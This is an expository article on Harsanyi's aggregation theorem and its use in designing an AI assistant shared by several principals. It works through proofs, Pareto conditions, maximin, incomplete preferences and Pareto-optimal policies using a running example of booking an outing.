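# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the objective of an AI assistant shared by several people

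## An assistant with several people to serve

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics about choosing on behalf of a group. The economist John Harsanyi published it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose every member of a group has consistent preferences about risky prospects, whoever decides for them does too, and the decider follows the members' preferences whenever they are unanimous. Then, by the theorem, the decider must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi was writing about social welfare, but researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want them to, have since applied the theorem to software with several users.

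A shared assistant is one AI system that acts for two or more principals, the people whose preferences it should serve. Suppose Alice and Bob share an assistant and ask it to book one outing for Saturday. Alice likes the concert best, then the museum, the boat trip, and the hike, and Bob's order is the reverse. Whatever the assistant books, at least one of them would have preferred something else. This can happen even when people have the same tastes. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in *Human Compatible* (2019), if everyone wants to rule the universe, most people will be disappointed.

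A modest requirement for the assistant is that it respect unanimity, preferring one option to another whenever Alice and Bob both do. This doesn't seem to help the assistant choose among these four outings, because Alice and Bob don't rank any two of them the same way. It is a little surprising, then, that anyone would derive a whole objective from it. Does respecting unanimity really commit the assistant to maximizing a weighted sum, w1u1 + w2u2, where u1 and u2 are numbers that represent what Alice and Bob want and w1 and w2 are fixed weights?

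### Preferences over lotteries

The theorem gets its grip from risk. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, and most bookings are lotteries whether anyone likes it or not: the concert may sell out, the boat may stay in harbour. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four conditions on preferences over lotteries, the expected-utility axioms. For Alice they come to this:

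- Completeness: of any two lotteries, Alice prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered the museum or a coin toss between the concert and the hike, she has an answer.
- Transitivity: if she ranks one lottery at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third. She puts the concert above the museum and the museum above the boat trip, so she puts the concert above the boat trip.
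- Continuity: if she prefers one lottery to a second and the second to a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other gamble between them is worse. She would give up the museum for a 99% chance of the concert with the hike otherwise, and she would not give it up for a 1% chance.
- Independence: if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does when the same chance of a third comes with both. She prefers the museum to the boat trip, so she prefers "the museum, or the hike if the car won't start" to "the boat trip, or the hike if the car won't start".

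People break these rules, and philosophers dispute whether anyone has to follow them, especially independence. But anyone who follows them behaves as if maximizing the expected value of some number, now called VNM utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved this in the 1940s.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how to build a utility scale. Alice's worst outing, the hike, gets utility 0, and her best, the concert, gets 1. The museum's utility is the chance of the concert, with the hike as the alternative, that she considers exactly as good as the museum for sure. If that chance is 80%, the museum has utility 0.8. If the same method gives the boat trip a utility of 0.5, we can work out the utility of a coin toss between the museum and the boat trip by replacing each outing with the gamble she considers equally good. She then has a 65% chance of the concert overall (half of 80% plus half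 of 50%). The coin toss therefore has utility 0.65, the average of 0.8 and 0.5, because each utility is a chance of the concert and the coin toss averages those chances.

The 0.8 describes which gambles Alice would take. Whether it also measures how much good the museum would do her is contested.

The choice of 0 and 1 as the endpoints of Alice's scale was arbitrary. With different endpoints, each number u would become au + b, where a is positive, much as Celsius converts to Fahrenheit. This affine rescaling doesn't change her preferences. The expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so whichever lottery had the higher expected number still has it. For example, if all of Alice's numbers are multiplied by ten, the museum goes from 0.8 to 8, and a lottery with an 85% chance of the concert and a 15% chance of the hike goes from 0.85 to 8.5. She takes the lottery either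 way. The same holds for every other choice she could face, so nothing in her behaviour can show which set of numbers is "really" hers.

This freedom is harmless when the assistant serves one person, but not when it adds up several people's utilities. Suppose that Bob's utilities, on a scale from 0 for his worst outing to 1 for his best, are as follows.

| Outing | Alice | Bob | Sum | Sum with Alice's numbers times ten |
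|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Museum | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| Boat trip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Hike | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The museum has the highest sum with the first set of numbers, but the concert does with the second, even though Alice's and Bob's preferences haven't changed. Multiplying Alice's utilities by ten has the same effect as giving her ten times the weight. So even if the assistant must maximize some weighted sum, it still has many to choose from, and Alice's and Bob's choices don't provide a common scale for deciding which one to use.

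### What respect for unanimity requires

Harsanyi's 1955 condition, Pareto indifference, requires the assistant to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every principal is. Alice and Bob rank every pair of outings in opposite ways, and neither is indifferent between any two, so the condition doesn't constrain the assistant when it compares single outings. It does once lotteries are included. Alice is indifferent between the boat trip and a coin toss between the concert and the hike, since both have utility 0.5 for her. Bob is also indifferent between them, so the assistant must be too. If the assistant also obeys the expected-utility axioms, its utility for the boat trip must be exactly halfway between its utilities for the concert and the hike.

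Strong Pareto adds to Pareto indifference the requirement that the assistant prefer one lottery to another whenever at least one principal does and no principal has the opposite preference. Suppose Bob hears that the boat stops at an island with a good footpath, and now likes the boat trip better than the coin toss, while Alice still doesn't mind which she gets. Under strong Pareto the assistant must prefer the boat trip. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi suggested, in a footnote, adding a strong version, though he did not need it to derive the weighted sum. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), an economics paper, states that strong Pareto implies Pareto indifference, and that Pareto indifference plus a rational planner is enough for a weighted sum.

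Under these conditions, the assistant has no preferences of its own. If its developer earns a commission on boat tickets, the assistant may not favour the boat for that reason. Harsanyi similarly wanted a society's judgments to rest on individuals and to leave out what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values".

Even a slight preference between options that leave everyone it serves indifferent can lead an assistant to act against all their wishes, as Alex Mennen shows in the forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. Suppose the assistant slightly prefers the boat trip to the coin toss, while Alice and Bob are indifferent between them. Now add to the coin toss a tiny chance of a free dinner that both of them want. Alice and Bob now prefer the coin toss, but if the chance of dinner is small enough, the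 assistant still prefers the boat trip and books it. Such a chance exists however slight the assistant's preference is. Mennen can therefore derive Pareto indifference from the requirement that the assistant prefer whatever all its principals prefer, which looks harder to reject. The derivation needs only the expected-utility axioms and at least one pair of options on which everybody has the same strict preference.

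### When the assistant has to learn what people want

So far Alice and Bob have given the assistant their utilities, but a real assistant has to infer them. A standard model of that task is the assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. One person and one machine act in the same environment. The machine tries to maximize the person's reward (a number for how well things go by that person's own standards), but it starts out uncertain what the reward is and must infer it from what the person does. The slides for Russell's talk *Provably Beneficial AI* describe what happens when both sides play well: the human teaches, and the robot asks questions, defers and lets the human switch it off. Both have the same objective, so the person has no reason to mislead the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies the same game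 with several people. Their preferences differ, so no behaviour can suit everyone perfectly, and the designer has to choose a function that combines the separate rewards into one objective. This could be the sum, which Harsanyi's theorem is an argument for, or the smallest reward, which protects whoever does worst. In the table above, the sum selects the museum and the smallest-reward rule selects the boat trip. The game also stops being fully cooperative, because the assistant pursues the combined objective while each person pursues his or her own reward. Bob prefers the boat trip to the museum, and under the sum he can get it by behaving as though it were worth 0.7 to him instead of 0.5.

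### How the theorem reached AI

Harsanyi was defending an unfashionable idea, that social welfare is a sum of individual utilities. *Cardinal Welfare* opens by conceding that the old version, in which anyone could measure and compare those utilities by intuition, had not survived the criticism of the Pareto school of economists. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with an arbitrary function, which each person could choose according to their own ethical or political judgments. Harsanyi's theorem removes most of that freedom, because anyone who accepts the axioms and Pareto indifference can choose only the weights in the sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rate the theorem a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory, and complain that ethicists have largely neglected it.

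Mennen's post, which was online by January 2013, applied the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI would have to combine everyone's preferences, and many participants in the discussion disliked the idea of adding them up. Mennen argued from the theorem that any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that is worse for everyone. One commenter thought this oversold the mathematics. The commenter said that people who dislike a theorem's conclusion should say which premise to drop, and that the post had omitted the premise of a fixed set of people with fixed preferences. Mennen added it. In much of the later argument about the theorem, critics have likewise responded to its conclusion by re-examining its premises.

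In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider individuals, companies or states that jointly build an agent. These principals want a Pareto-optimal policy from it, meaning one that can't be changed to help one principal without hurting another. As Critch and Russell state Harsanyi's theorem, such a policy maximizes a fixed-weight sum of the principals' expected utilities, provided that the principals share the same prior beliefs about what each policy would lead to. This claim concerns which policies are efficient, not what a rational assistant must prefer, though writers on AI often attribute both claims to Harsanyi. Critch and Russell found that when the principals' beliefs differ, fixed weights are no longer enough, and each principal's weight should shift with the accuracy of that principal's predictions.

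Two years later, *Human Compatible* presented the theorem to a general audience. Russell first considers a machine that is loyal only to its owner. In his example, it frees her for an anniversary dinner by delaying the plane of the secretary-general she was due to meet. He then turns to machines that count everyone's preferences equally, and credits Harsanyi with "a kind of proof" that moral decisions should maximize average utility. Russell thinks the theorem supports a utilitarian starting point for machine design, but he does not treat it as conclusive, and he warns that it rests on an unstated assumption that people share the same beliefs.

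In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the "preferentist" approach that they think dominates the field. Two of its four theses bear directly on Harsanyi's argument: that rational agents maximize expected utility, and that an AI system with several principals should satisfy their aggregate preferences. They propose instead that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people with a stake in each system negotiate those norms.

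Researchers who train language models have found a practical use for the theorem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, fit a reward function to them and tune the model to score well on it. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi and adds the condition that all users count equally to justify a reward function that sums the users' utilities. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities are for definite outcomes, whereas the theorem concerns utilities for lotteries. This difference matters more than a footnote suggests, because without lotteries Alice and Bob rank every pair of outings in opposite ways, so unanimity places no constraint on the assistant.

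## What Harsanyi's theorem says and how it is proved

For a shared assistant, Harsanyi's theorem has four premises:

1. The group of principals is fixed. They and the assistant compare the same lotteries and agree on the probabilities.
2. Each principal's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
3. The assistant's preferences satisfy them too.
4. Pareto indifference holds: if every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the assistant.

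Choose any VNM utilities u1, ..., un for the principals and any VNM utility u0 for the assistant. Then there are numbers w1, ..., wn and b such that, for every lottery,

u0 = w1u1 + ... + wnun + b.

The constant b adds the same amount to every option, so it never affects a choice. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the theorem in this form. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, point out the converse, that an assistant with a utility of this form always satisfies Pareto indifference.

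None of the premises mentions adding utilities or comparing one person's with another's. The sum comes from the way expected utility averages over chances.

### The proof for Alice and Bob

Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, give a short proof that can be drawn on a graph when there are two people. Each lottery is a point whose first coordinate is Alice's expected utility and whose second is Bob's. On the scales used earlier, the concert is at (1, 0), the museum at (0.8, 0.3), the boat trip at (0.5, 0.5) and the hike at (0, 1). A fair coin toss between two outings lies halfway between their points, and a biased toss lies nearer the more likely outing. The lotteries over these four outings therefore fill a triangle with the concert, the museum and the hike at its corners. The boat trip lies on the side between the concert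 and the hike.

Start with Pareto indifference. Two lotteries at the same point have the same expected utility for Alice and the same expected utility for Bob. Both people are indifferent between them, so the assistant must be too, and u0 must have the same value for both. In other words, u0 depends only on the point. There is some function F such that

u0(p) = F(u1(p), u2(p)) for every lottery p.

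So far F could be almost anything, such as the product of the two utilities or the smaller of them.

Now bring in expected utility. Take two lotteries p and q, at points P and Q, and consider the lottery that gives p with probability t and q otherwise. Alice's expected utility for this mixture is t times her utility for p plus (1 − t) times her utility for q, and the same goes for Bob. The mixture therefore lies at tP + (1 − t)Q. The assistant also obeys the axioms, so its utility for the mixture is the same kind of average. Hence

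F(tP + (1 − t)Q) = tF(P) + (1 − t)F(Q).

This means that F changes at a constant rate along any straight line. Neither the product nor the smaller utility does, because both are 0 at the concert and at the hike, but halfway between them the product is 0.25 and the smaller utility is 0.5.

All that remains is to find the weights. Suppose the assistant's utility is 0.9 for the concert, 1 for the museum and 0 for the hike. We need

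- w1 + b = 0.9
- 0.8w1 + 0.3w2 + b = 1
- w2 + b = 0

and the only solution is w1 = 3.7, w2 = 2.8 and b = −2.8. Every other point in the triangle is a mixture of the three corners, so the formula holds there as well. For the boat trip it gives 0.45, which is halfway between the concert and the hike, as Pareto indifference requires.

With more outcomes, the region may have more than three corners. We can then fit the formula to any three lotteries whose points form a triangle. For any point R outside the triangle, a line from R to a point inside the triangle lies partly within it, where F and the formula agree. Both change at a steady rate along the whole line, so they also agree at R. If the lotteries' points all lie on a single line, the argument still works, but more than one pair of weights fits. The same reasoning applies to larger groups in more dimensions.

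Coulhon and Mongin call Harsanyi's original proof faulty and identify a mistake in the version he published in 1977. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that his proof depended on an assumption he didn't state until 1992, roughly that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. The graph-paper proof doesn't need this assumption, which Alice and Bob's shared outing violates because the assistant can't send Alice to the concert and Bob on the hike.

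Still, the assumption makes it easier to see why utilities add. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use it in a proof that relies on a comparison like this one. Suppose the assistant can book separate outings for Alice and Bob and is comparing two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both people their favourite outings and tails gives both their worst. In the second, heads gives Alice her favourite and Bob his worst, and tails does the reverse. Each person has a 50% chance of a favourite outing either way, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the assistant must be as well. If the assistant's utility for giving both people their worst outings is set at 0, its utility for giving both their favourites must equal its utility for giving only Alice her favourite plus its utility for giving only Bob his. Anyone who thinks it matters whether Alice and Bob get their favourite outings together or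 only one of them does has to reject one of the premises.

### Negative, zero and positive weights

Pareto indifference by itself allows weights of any sign. In the outing example, it requires only that the assistant's utility for the boat trip be halfway between its utilities for the concert and the hike. An assistant could therefore assign 1 to the concert, the boat trip and the hike, and 0 to the museum. Solving the three equations again gives w1 = −10, w2 = −10 and b = 11. This assistant satisfies Pareto indifference but minimizes the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. It chooses a gamble with a 75% chance of the concert and a 25% chance of the hike over the museum, even though Alice and Bob both prefer the museum. The museum is worth 0.8 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob, while the gamble is worth 0.75 to her and 0.25 to him.

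A natural fix is to require the assistant to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every principal does. As Danan and colleagues state the theorem, an assistant that obeys the expected-utility axioms meets this requirement exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities with no negative weights. Bob's weight can still be zero, in which case the assistant ignores his preferences completely.

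Strong Pareto rules that out here. Alice is indifferent between the museum and a gamble with an 80% chance of the concert and a 20% chance of the hike. Bob prefers the museum, which is worth 0.3 to him against 0.2 for the gamble, so strong Pareto requires the assistant to prefer it too. The assistant's utility for the museum exceeds its utility for the gamble by 0.1w2, so w2 must be positive. Similarly, Bob is indifferent between the museum and a gamble with a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of the hike, while Alice prefers the museum by 0.1, so w1 must be positive too.

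### When different weights give the same ranking

The weights can be calculated from the same two comparisons. With the weights of 3.7 and 2.8 found earlier, the assistant's utility for the museum is 0.28 higher than for the gamble with an 80% chance of the concert, and 0.37 higher than for the gamble with a 70% chance. These differences equal 0.1w2 and 0.1w1 respectively. Only one person's utility differs in each comparison, so no other pair of weights would fit. Coulhon and Mongin report a general result by Peter Fishburn that the weights are unique if and only if, for each principal, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that principal has a preference. They also prove that such pairs exist for every principal if and only if no principal's utility is an affine combination of the others', meaning a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

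If the museum closes, this condition fails. For the three remaining outings, Bob's utility is always 1 minus Alice's, and the weighted sum becomes

w1u1 + w2(1 − u1) = (w1 − w2)u1 + w2.

Only the difference between the weights affects the ranking. An assistant with weights of 10 for Alice and 9 for Bob always does what Alice wants, as it would with weights of 1 and 0. Its developer could truthfully say it gives the two people almost equal weight. Strong Pareto doesn't rule this out, because Alice and Bob have opposite preferences over every pair of lotteries unless both are indifferent.

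Fleurbaey and Mongin give an example with three people, in which the third person's utility is the sum of the other two: u3 = u1 + u2. Suppose the assistant gives everyone a weight of 1. Its utility is then

u1 + u2 + u3 = 2u1 + 2u2.

But 4u1 + 4u2 − 2u3 also equals 2u1 + 2u2, and so does −u1 − u2 + 3u3. All three formulas describe the same assistant with the same preferences, which satisfy strong Pareto. A negative weight in such a formula is therefore not evidence that the assistant works against anyone. Strong Pareto guarantees that at least one set of weights is entirely positive. Coulhon and Mongin had thought that overlapping utilities could make this impossible, but the version of the theorem that Mongin later stated with Fleurbaey includes the guarantee.

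Overlap of this kind is unavoidable in large groups. The utilities of n people can be independent in the required sense only if there are at least n + 1 possible outcomes. With four outings, the utilities of at most three users can be independent. An assistant that chooses among a hundred outcomes for a thousand users has no unique set of weights, whatever those users want.

The theorem also falls short of a rule that a developer could adopt because it applies to only one set of preferences at a time. Coulhon and Mongin, following the economist Amartya Sen, stress that it doesn't require the weights to stay the same when preferences change. Suppose the assistant weights Alice and Bob 3 to 1, and Bob then decides that he likes museums. The assistant could switch the weights to 1 to 3 and satisfy every premise before and after the change. Equal treatment can't be defined within this framework,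 because it concerns what the assistant would do if Alice and Bob swapped preferences.

Coulhon and Mongin therefore prove a second theorem, about rules that produce a utility for the assistant from any list of individual utilities. They require the assistant's utility for a lottery to depend only on the numbers that the principals assign to it, in the same way for every lottery and every list. The weights must then be the same for all lists, and they must be equal to each other if swapping people's utilities doesn't change the result. Coulhon and Mongin emphasize that they don't separately assume that utilities are comparable between people. But the rule uses the numbers as given, so it works as intended only if someone has already chosen the scales.

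### Why maximin fails

Many people would rather protect whoever does worst than maximize a sum. The rule for doing this is maximin: choose the option with the highest minimum utility. Suppose there are three outcomes, with these utilities for Alice and Bob:

| Option | Alice | Bob | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 0.5 expected | 0.5 expected | depends on the method |

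Alice and Bob both prefer the coin to the compromise C. Whether a maximin assistant agrees depends on when it takes the minimum.

The assistant could take the minimum of the two utilities in each outcome and then average. The minimum is 0 whether the coin selects A or B, so the coin scores 0 and the assistant picks C, although both people prefer the coin. This assistant obeys the expected-utility axioms, because it maximizes the expected value of a number attached to each outcome. By the theorem, it must therefore violate the Pareto condition. With only these three outcomes, its utility is a weighted sum with negative weights, −2u1 − 2u2 + 2, so a rule meant to protect the worst-off minimizes the total. If a fourth outcome worth 0.5 to each person is added, the assistant also violates Pareto indifference, because it scores that outcome at 0.5 and the coin at 0, though Alice and Bob are indifferent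 between them.

The assistant could instead work out each person's expected utility first and then take the minimum. The coin toss between A and B now scores 0.5 and C scores 0.4, so the assistant picks the toss, as Alice and Bob want. But this rule violates independence. The assistant prefers C, which scores 0.4, to A, which scores 0, so under independence it should also prefer a coin toss between C and B to one between A and B. The toss between C and B gives Alice 0.2 and Bob 0.7, so it scores only 0.2, and the assistant prefers the toss between A and B.

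Some critics of Harsanyi defend this reversal, arguing that the coin gives each person a fair chance. Fleurbaey and Mongin see two serious ways of resisting the theorem, which match the two versions of maximin. One is to deny, as Peter Diamond did in 1967, that whoever decides for a group must satisfy the expected-utility axioms. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* cites a 2013 paper in which Yves Sprumont takes this approach and derives an egalitarian rule. The other is to reject the Pareto principle when there is risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point to several philosophers and economists who accept the principle for outcomes that are certain but not for gambles. The assistant that chose C would satisfy this weaker principle, because Alice and Bob disagree about every pair of A, B and C.

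Alex Mennen, in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, thinks that designers should keep the axioms and drop any extra term for equality. He thinks intuitions about sharing out good things are unreliable guides to sharing out utility. His argument has some merit. If each extra pound adds less to a person's utility than the one before, a sum of utilities can already favour dividing money evenly, and an equality term would count the same concern twice. But this doesn't settle the case of A, B and C, where the numbers are utilities from the start.

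### Assistants that nearly respect unanimity

A real assistant is unlikely to respect unanimity perfectly, so the theorem is of little practical use unless an objective that violates unanimity only slightly still resembles a weighted sum. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proves that it does, as long as the assistant obeys the expected-utility axioms.

Nascimento allows the assistant a margin of error, ε. If every principal ranks lottery x at least as high as lottery y, the assistant's utility for x may be lower than its utility for y by at most ε. An assistant meets this condition exactly when some weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with no negative weights, is within ε/2 of the assistant's utility for every lottery.

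Suppose the assistant adds Alice's and Bob's utilities but gives the boat trip a bonus of 0.04, because its developer earns a commission on the tickets. Its utility is 1.04 for the boat trip and 1 for a coin toss between the concert and the hike. Alice and Bob are indifferent between these, so the assistant violates Pareto indifference by 0.04, and no other comparison produces a larger violation. The sum u1 + u2 plus 0.02 is 0.02 too low for the boat trip and 0.02 too high for the other outings. No weighted sum plus a constant comes closer, since each gives the boat trip and the coin toss the same value. Nascimento shows that whenever there are finitely many outcomes, the distance to the nearest weighted sum without negative weights is exactly half the largest violation.

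The assistant must rank any two lotteries in the same order as that nearby sum if their sums differ by more than ε. If the difference is ε or less, the assistant can rank them either way. In the plain sum, the museum scores 1.1 and the boat trip scores 1, so a bonus of 0.04 for the boat trip doesn't change the booking, but a bonus of 0.12 does.

Whether ε is small depends on the scale of the assistant's utility, since multiplying that utility by ten multiplies every violation by ten without changing the assistant's behavior. The useful comparison is between ε and the gap in utility between the assistant's best and worst options. If ε is as large as that gap, every assistant satisfies the condition. For example, the maximin assistant that picked C has utilities from 0 to 0.4, and it violates Pareto by 0.4, the whole gap, when it chooses C over the coin. No weighted sum without negative weights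 approximates its utility better than a constant does, and a constant represents an assistant that is indifferent between all options.

Nascimento also finds that relaxing strong Pareto by the same margin no longer guarantees that every weight is positive, and proposes a more demanding condition that does. All these results assume that the assistant satisfies the expected-utility axioms exactly, so they don't apply to an assistant that is slightly inconsistent about risk.

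### Principals who can't decide

Completeness requires Bob to be able to rank any two lotteries, but he may be undecided about some. Danan and colleagues drop this axiom for the principals and the assistant and keep the others, with a slightly stronger form of continuity. They represent an undecided person by a set of utility functions, and the person ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If Bob's utility for the museum could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, he can't rank it against the boat trip, which he puts at 0.5, but he definitely prefers the hike to the museum.

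Suppose the assistant ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever all the principals do. Danan and colleagues prove, under a technical condition, that each utility function in the assistant's set is then a sum of one function from each principal's set, with weights that are never negative. The weights can depend on which functions are combined. In one of their examples, one person has a weight of 3/4 alongside one of the other person's possible utilities and 1/4 alongside another. If only Pareto indifference is assumed, the same person can count twice, with a positive weight on one possible utility and a negative weight on a different one. They call this bi-utilitarianism.

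This leaves the assistant a good deal of freedom. With equal weights, the museum's total is between 0.9 and 1.4, and the boat trip's is 1. The assistant may keep the whole range and leave the two unranked, or settle on 0.3 for Bob and rank the museum higher. It may also leave options unranked when Alice and Bob each rank them. A developer who can't choose between weights of 1 to 1 and 10 to 1 could have the assistant rank two options only when both pairs of weights give the same ranking. With Bob's original numbers, the museum and the concert would then be unranked.

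Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, object that the conditions Danan and colleagues study allow the assistant to discard doubts that everybody shares. If Alice and Bob have identical tastes and neither can rank the museum against the boat trip, the assistant may still rank them. Kurata and Nakamura add a condition called Pareto*, which says that the assistant may not consider one lottery at least as good as another if no principal does. In this example, it prevents the assistant from ranking the outings in either direction.

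Their theorem reverses the direction of the one by Danan and colleagues, in which each of the assistant's utility functions must be a weighted sum of some combination of the principals' functions. Under Pareto*, every combination must produce one of the assistant's functions as a weighted sum. The proof assumes that all the principals' possible utilities rank some two outcomes the same way, such as any outing and no outing. Some of the weights may still be zero. If Alice has complete preferences, an assistant that follows only hers satisfies Pareto* and can ignore Bob's doubts and everything else he wants.

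## What efficiency alone requires of a policy

Harsanyi's theorem concerns an assistant that has preferences over every lottery. People often use his name for a separate, geometric fact about a single decision problem: every efficient, or Pareto-optimal, policy maximizes some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities.

The geometric result doesn't assume that the assistant has preferences. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* states the two results separately and describes the geometric one as a post-hoc interpretation, in which we infer from the outcome alone how much each person must have counted. In Harsanyi's theorem, the weights are part of the assistant's utility function and determine its choices. Critch and Russell derive the geometric result from their own lemma, not from Harsanyi's premises.

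### The Polytope Lemma

In Critch and Russell's model, a policy specifies the probability of each action the assistant might take next, given any history of observations and actions. Each principal judges a policy by the expected utility of its consequences. With two principals, every policy is therefore a point on the graph used earlier.

The lemma depends on the assistant being able to choose between policies at random. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, has the assistant draw a random number before receiving any input, use it to select a policy, and follow that policy from then on. Each principal's expected utility is then the average of its values under the possible policies, weighted by their probabilities. So if the assistant can reach two points on the graph, it can reach every point on the straight line between them, which means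 the region of reachable points is convex. When there are finitely many actions, observations and time steps, the region is a polygon, or a polytope if there are more than two principals, and each corner comes from a policy with no randomness.

If a point P is Pareto-optimal, the assistant can't reach any point that is better than P for both people. Those better points fill a quadrant above and to the right of P. The quadrant and the region the assistant can reach are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line separates them. The line must pass through P, and it can't slope upwards, because it would then cut into the quadrant. Its equation is therefore w1x + w2y = c, with neither weight negative. Every point the assistant can reach lies on this line or on the side away from the quadrant, so none has a higher weighted sum than P.

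For the four outings, the efficient points run from the concert at (1, 0) to the museum at (0.8, 0.3) and from there to the hike at (0, 1). If Bob's weight is 1, the hike has the highest weighted sum when Alice's weight is below 0.875, the museum when it is between 0.875 and 1.5, and the concert when it is above 1.5. Someone who sees the assistant book the museum therefore learns only that Alice's weight is between 0.875 and 1.5 times Bob's.

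A toss between the museum and the hike maximizes the weighted sum only when Alice's weight is exactly 0.875. At that weight, the museum, the hike and every toss between them have the same sum. A developer therefore can't get a particular toss by setting weights, because the assistant has no reason to choose it over the others. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticize weighted sums as a training target for this lack of control. They prefer Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best each person could get. With equal weights, that rule picks the museum with probability 2/3 and the hike otherwise, which is worth about 0.53 to each person.

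Reaching such a point may take little randomness. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, when a system is judged by its long-run average cost, a policy can reach any point on an edge between neighbouring efficient corners by randomizing in at most one state.

### If the assistant can't randomize

Suppose Alice and Bob won't accept a coin toss. The boat trip, at (0.5, 0.5), is then Pareto-optimal, since each of the other three outings is worse for either Alice or Bob. But no weights give it the highest weighted sum. If Alice's weight is larger, the concert has a higher sum than the boat trip, and if Bob's is larger, the hike does. If the weights are equal, the museum has the highest sum.

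Qiu and colleagues prove in general that, with deterministic policies, maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights still yields only Pareto-optimal policies but may not find all of them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that a designer restricted to deterministic policies may need more candidates than weighted sums can supply. Under this restriction, an assistant that books the boat trip is therefore making a Pareto-optimal choice, even though that choice maximizes no weighted sum.

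The boat trip becomes wasteful once Alice and Bob allow randomization. A lottery with a 65% chance of the museum and a 35% chance of the hike is worth 0.52 to Alice and 0.545 to Bob, so both prefer it to the boat trip.

### A weight of zero

Critch and Russell state in their Polytope Lemma that a policy is Pareto optimal "if and only if" it maximizes a weighted sum of the users' expected utilities, with weights of zero or more that add up to 1. The "if" direction is slightly wrong because it allows weights of zero. Suppose, using numbers from an example by Qiu and colleagues, that two options are each worth 0.8 to Alice, while Bob values one at 0.2 and the other at 0.7. An assistant that gives Alice a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 0 scores both options at 0.8, so it may choose the one that is worse for Bob. That choice maximizes the weighted sum but isn't Pareto optimal, since the other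 option is better for Bob and no worse for Alice.

The slip seems to come from a change of definition. Critch's earlier paper and Desai, Critch and Russell's *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* both call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both people. Under this weaker definition, the option worth 0.2 to Bob counts as Pareto-optimal because no other option is better for Alice, so allowing zero weights causes no error. *Servant of Many Masters* uses the stricter definition, which also rules out a policy if another is better for one person and no worse for the other, but it keeps the old condition on weights.

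Qiu and colleagues fix this. If the assistant can randomize, the policies that maximize a sum with strictly positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones, and allowing zero weights adds the policies that are efficient only in the weaker sense. The fix depends on the region having straight edges. If the region were a quarter circle around (0, 0), the point (1, 0) would be Pareto-optimal, but only a weight of zero for Bob would select it.

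### Weights that change with the problem

The lemma gives weights for one problem at a time and does not require them to stay the same from one problem to the next. They can change, for example, under John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, which picks the point that maximizes the product of two people's gains, with each gain measured from what that person would have without an agreement.

Suppose that on an ordinary weekend Alice and Bob's assistant can book only the concert or the hike, and that booking nothing is worth 0 to each of them. With randomization, the efficient points form the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The assistant maximizes the product of expected utilities, which is highest at (0.5, 0.5), so it tosses a fair coin. This choice maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities only if the weights are 1:1.

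On a festival weekend, the concert hall puts on something Alice likes much more. She is indifferent between the ordinary concert and a fair coin toss between the festival and the hike, so the festival is worth 2 on her existing scale. It is worth 0 to Bob, so the line now runs from (2, 0) to (0, 1). The product rule again leads to a fair coin toss, which gives the midpoint, (1, 0.5). But along this line Alice gains 2 for every 1 that Bob gives up, so the only weights compatible with that choice are 1:2, and Alice's weight relative to Bob's has halved because she has twice as much at stake.

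No fixed pair of weights produces both coin tosses. At 1:1 the assistant would book the festival outright, and at 1:2 it would book the hike outright on ordinary weekends. A rule can therefore choose efficiently in every problem without maximizing the same weighted sum in all of them.

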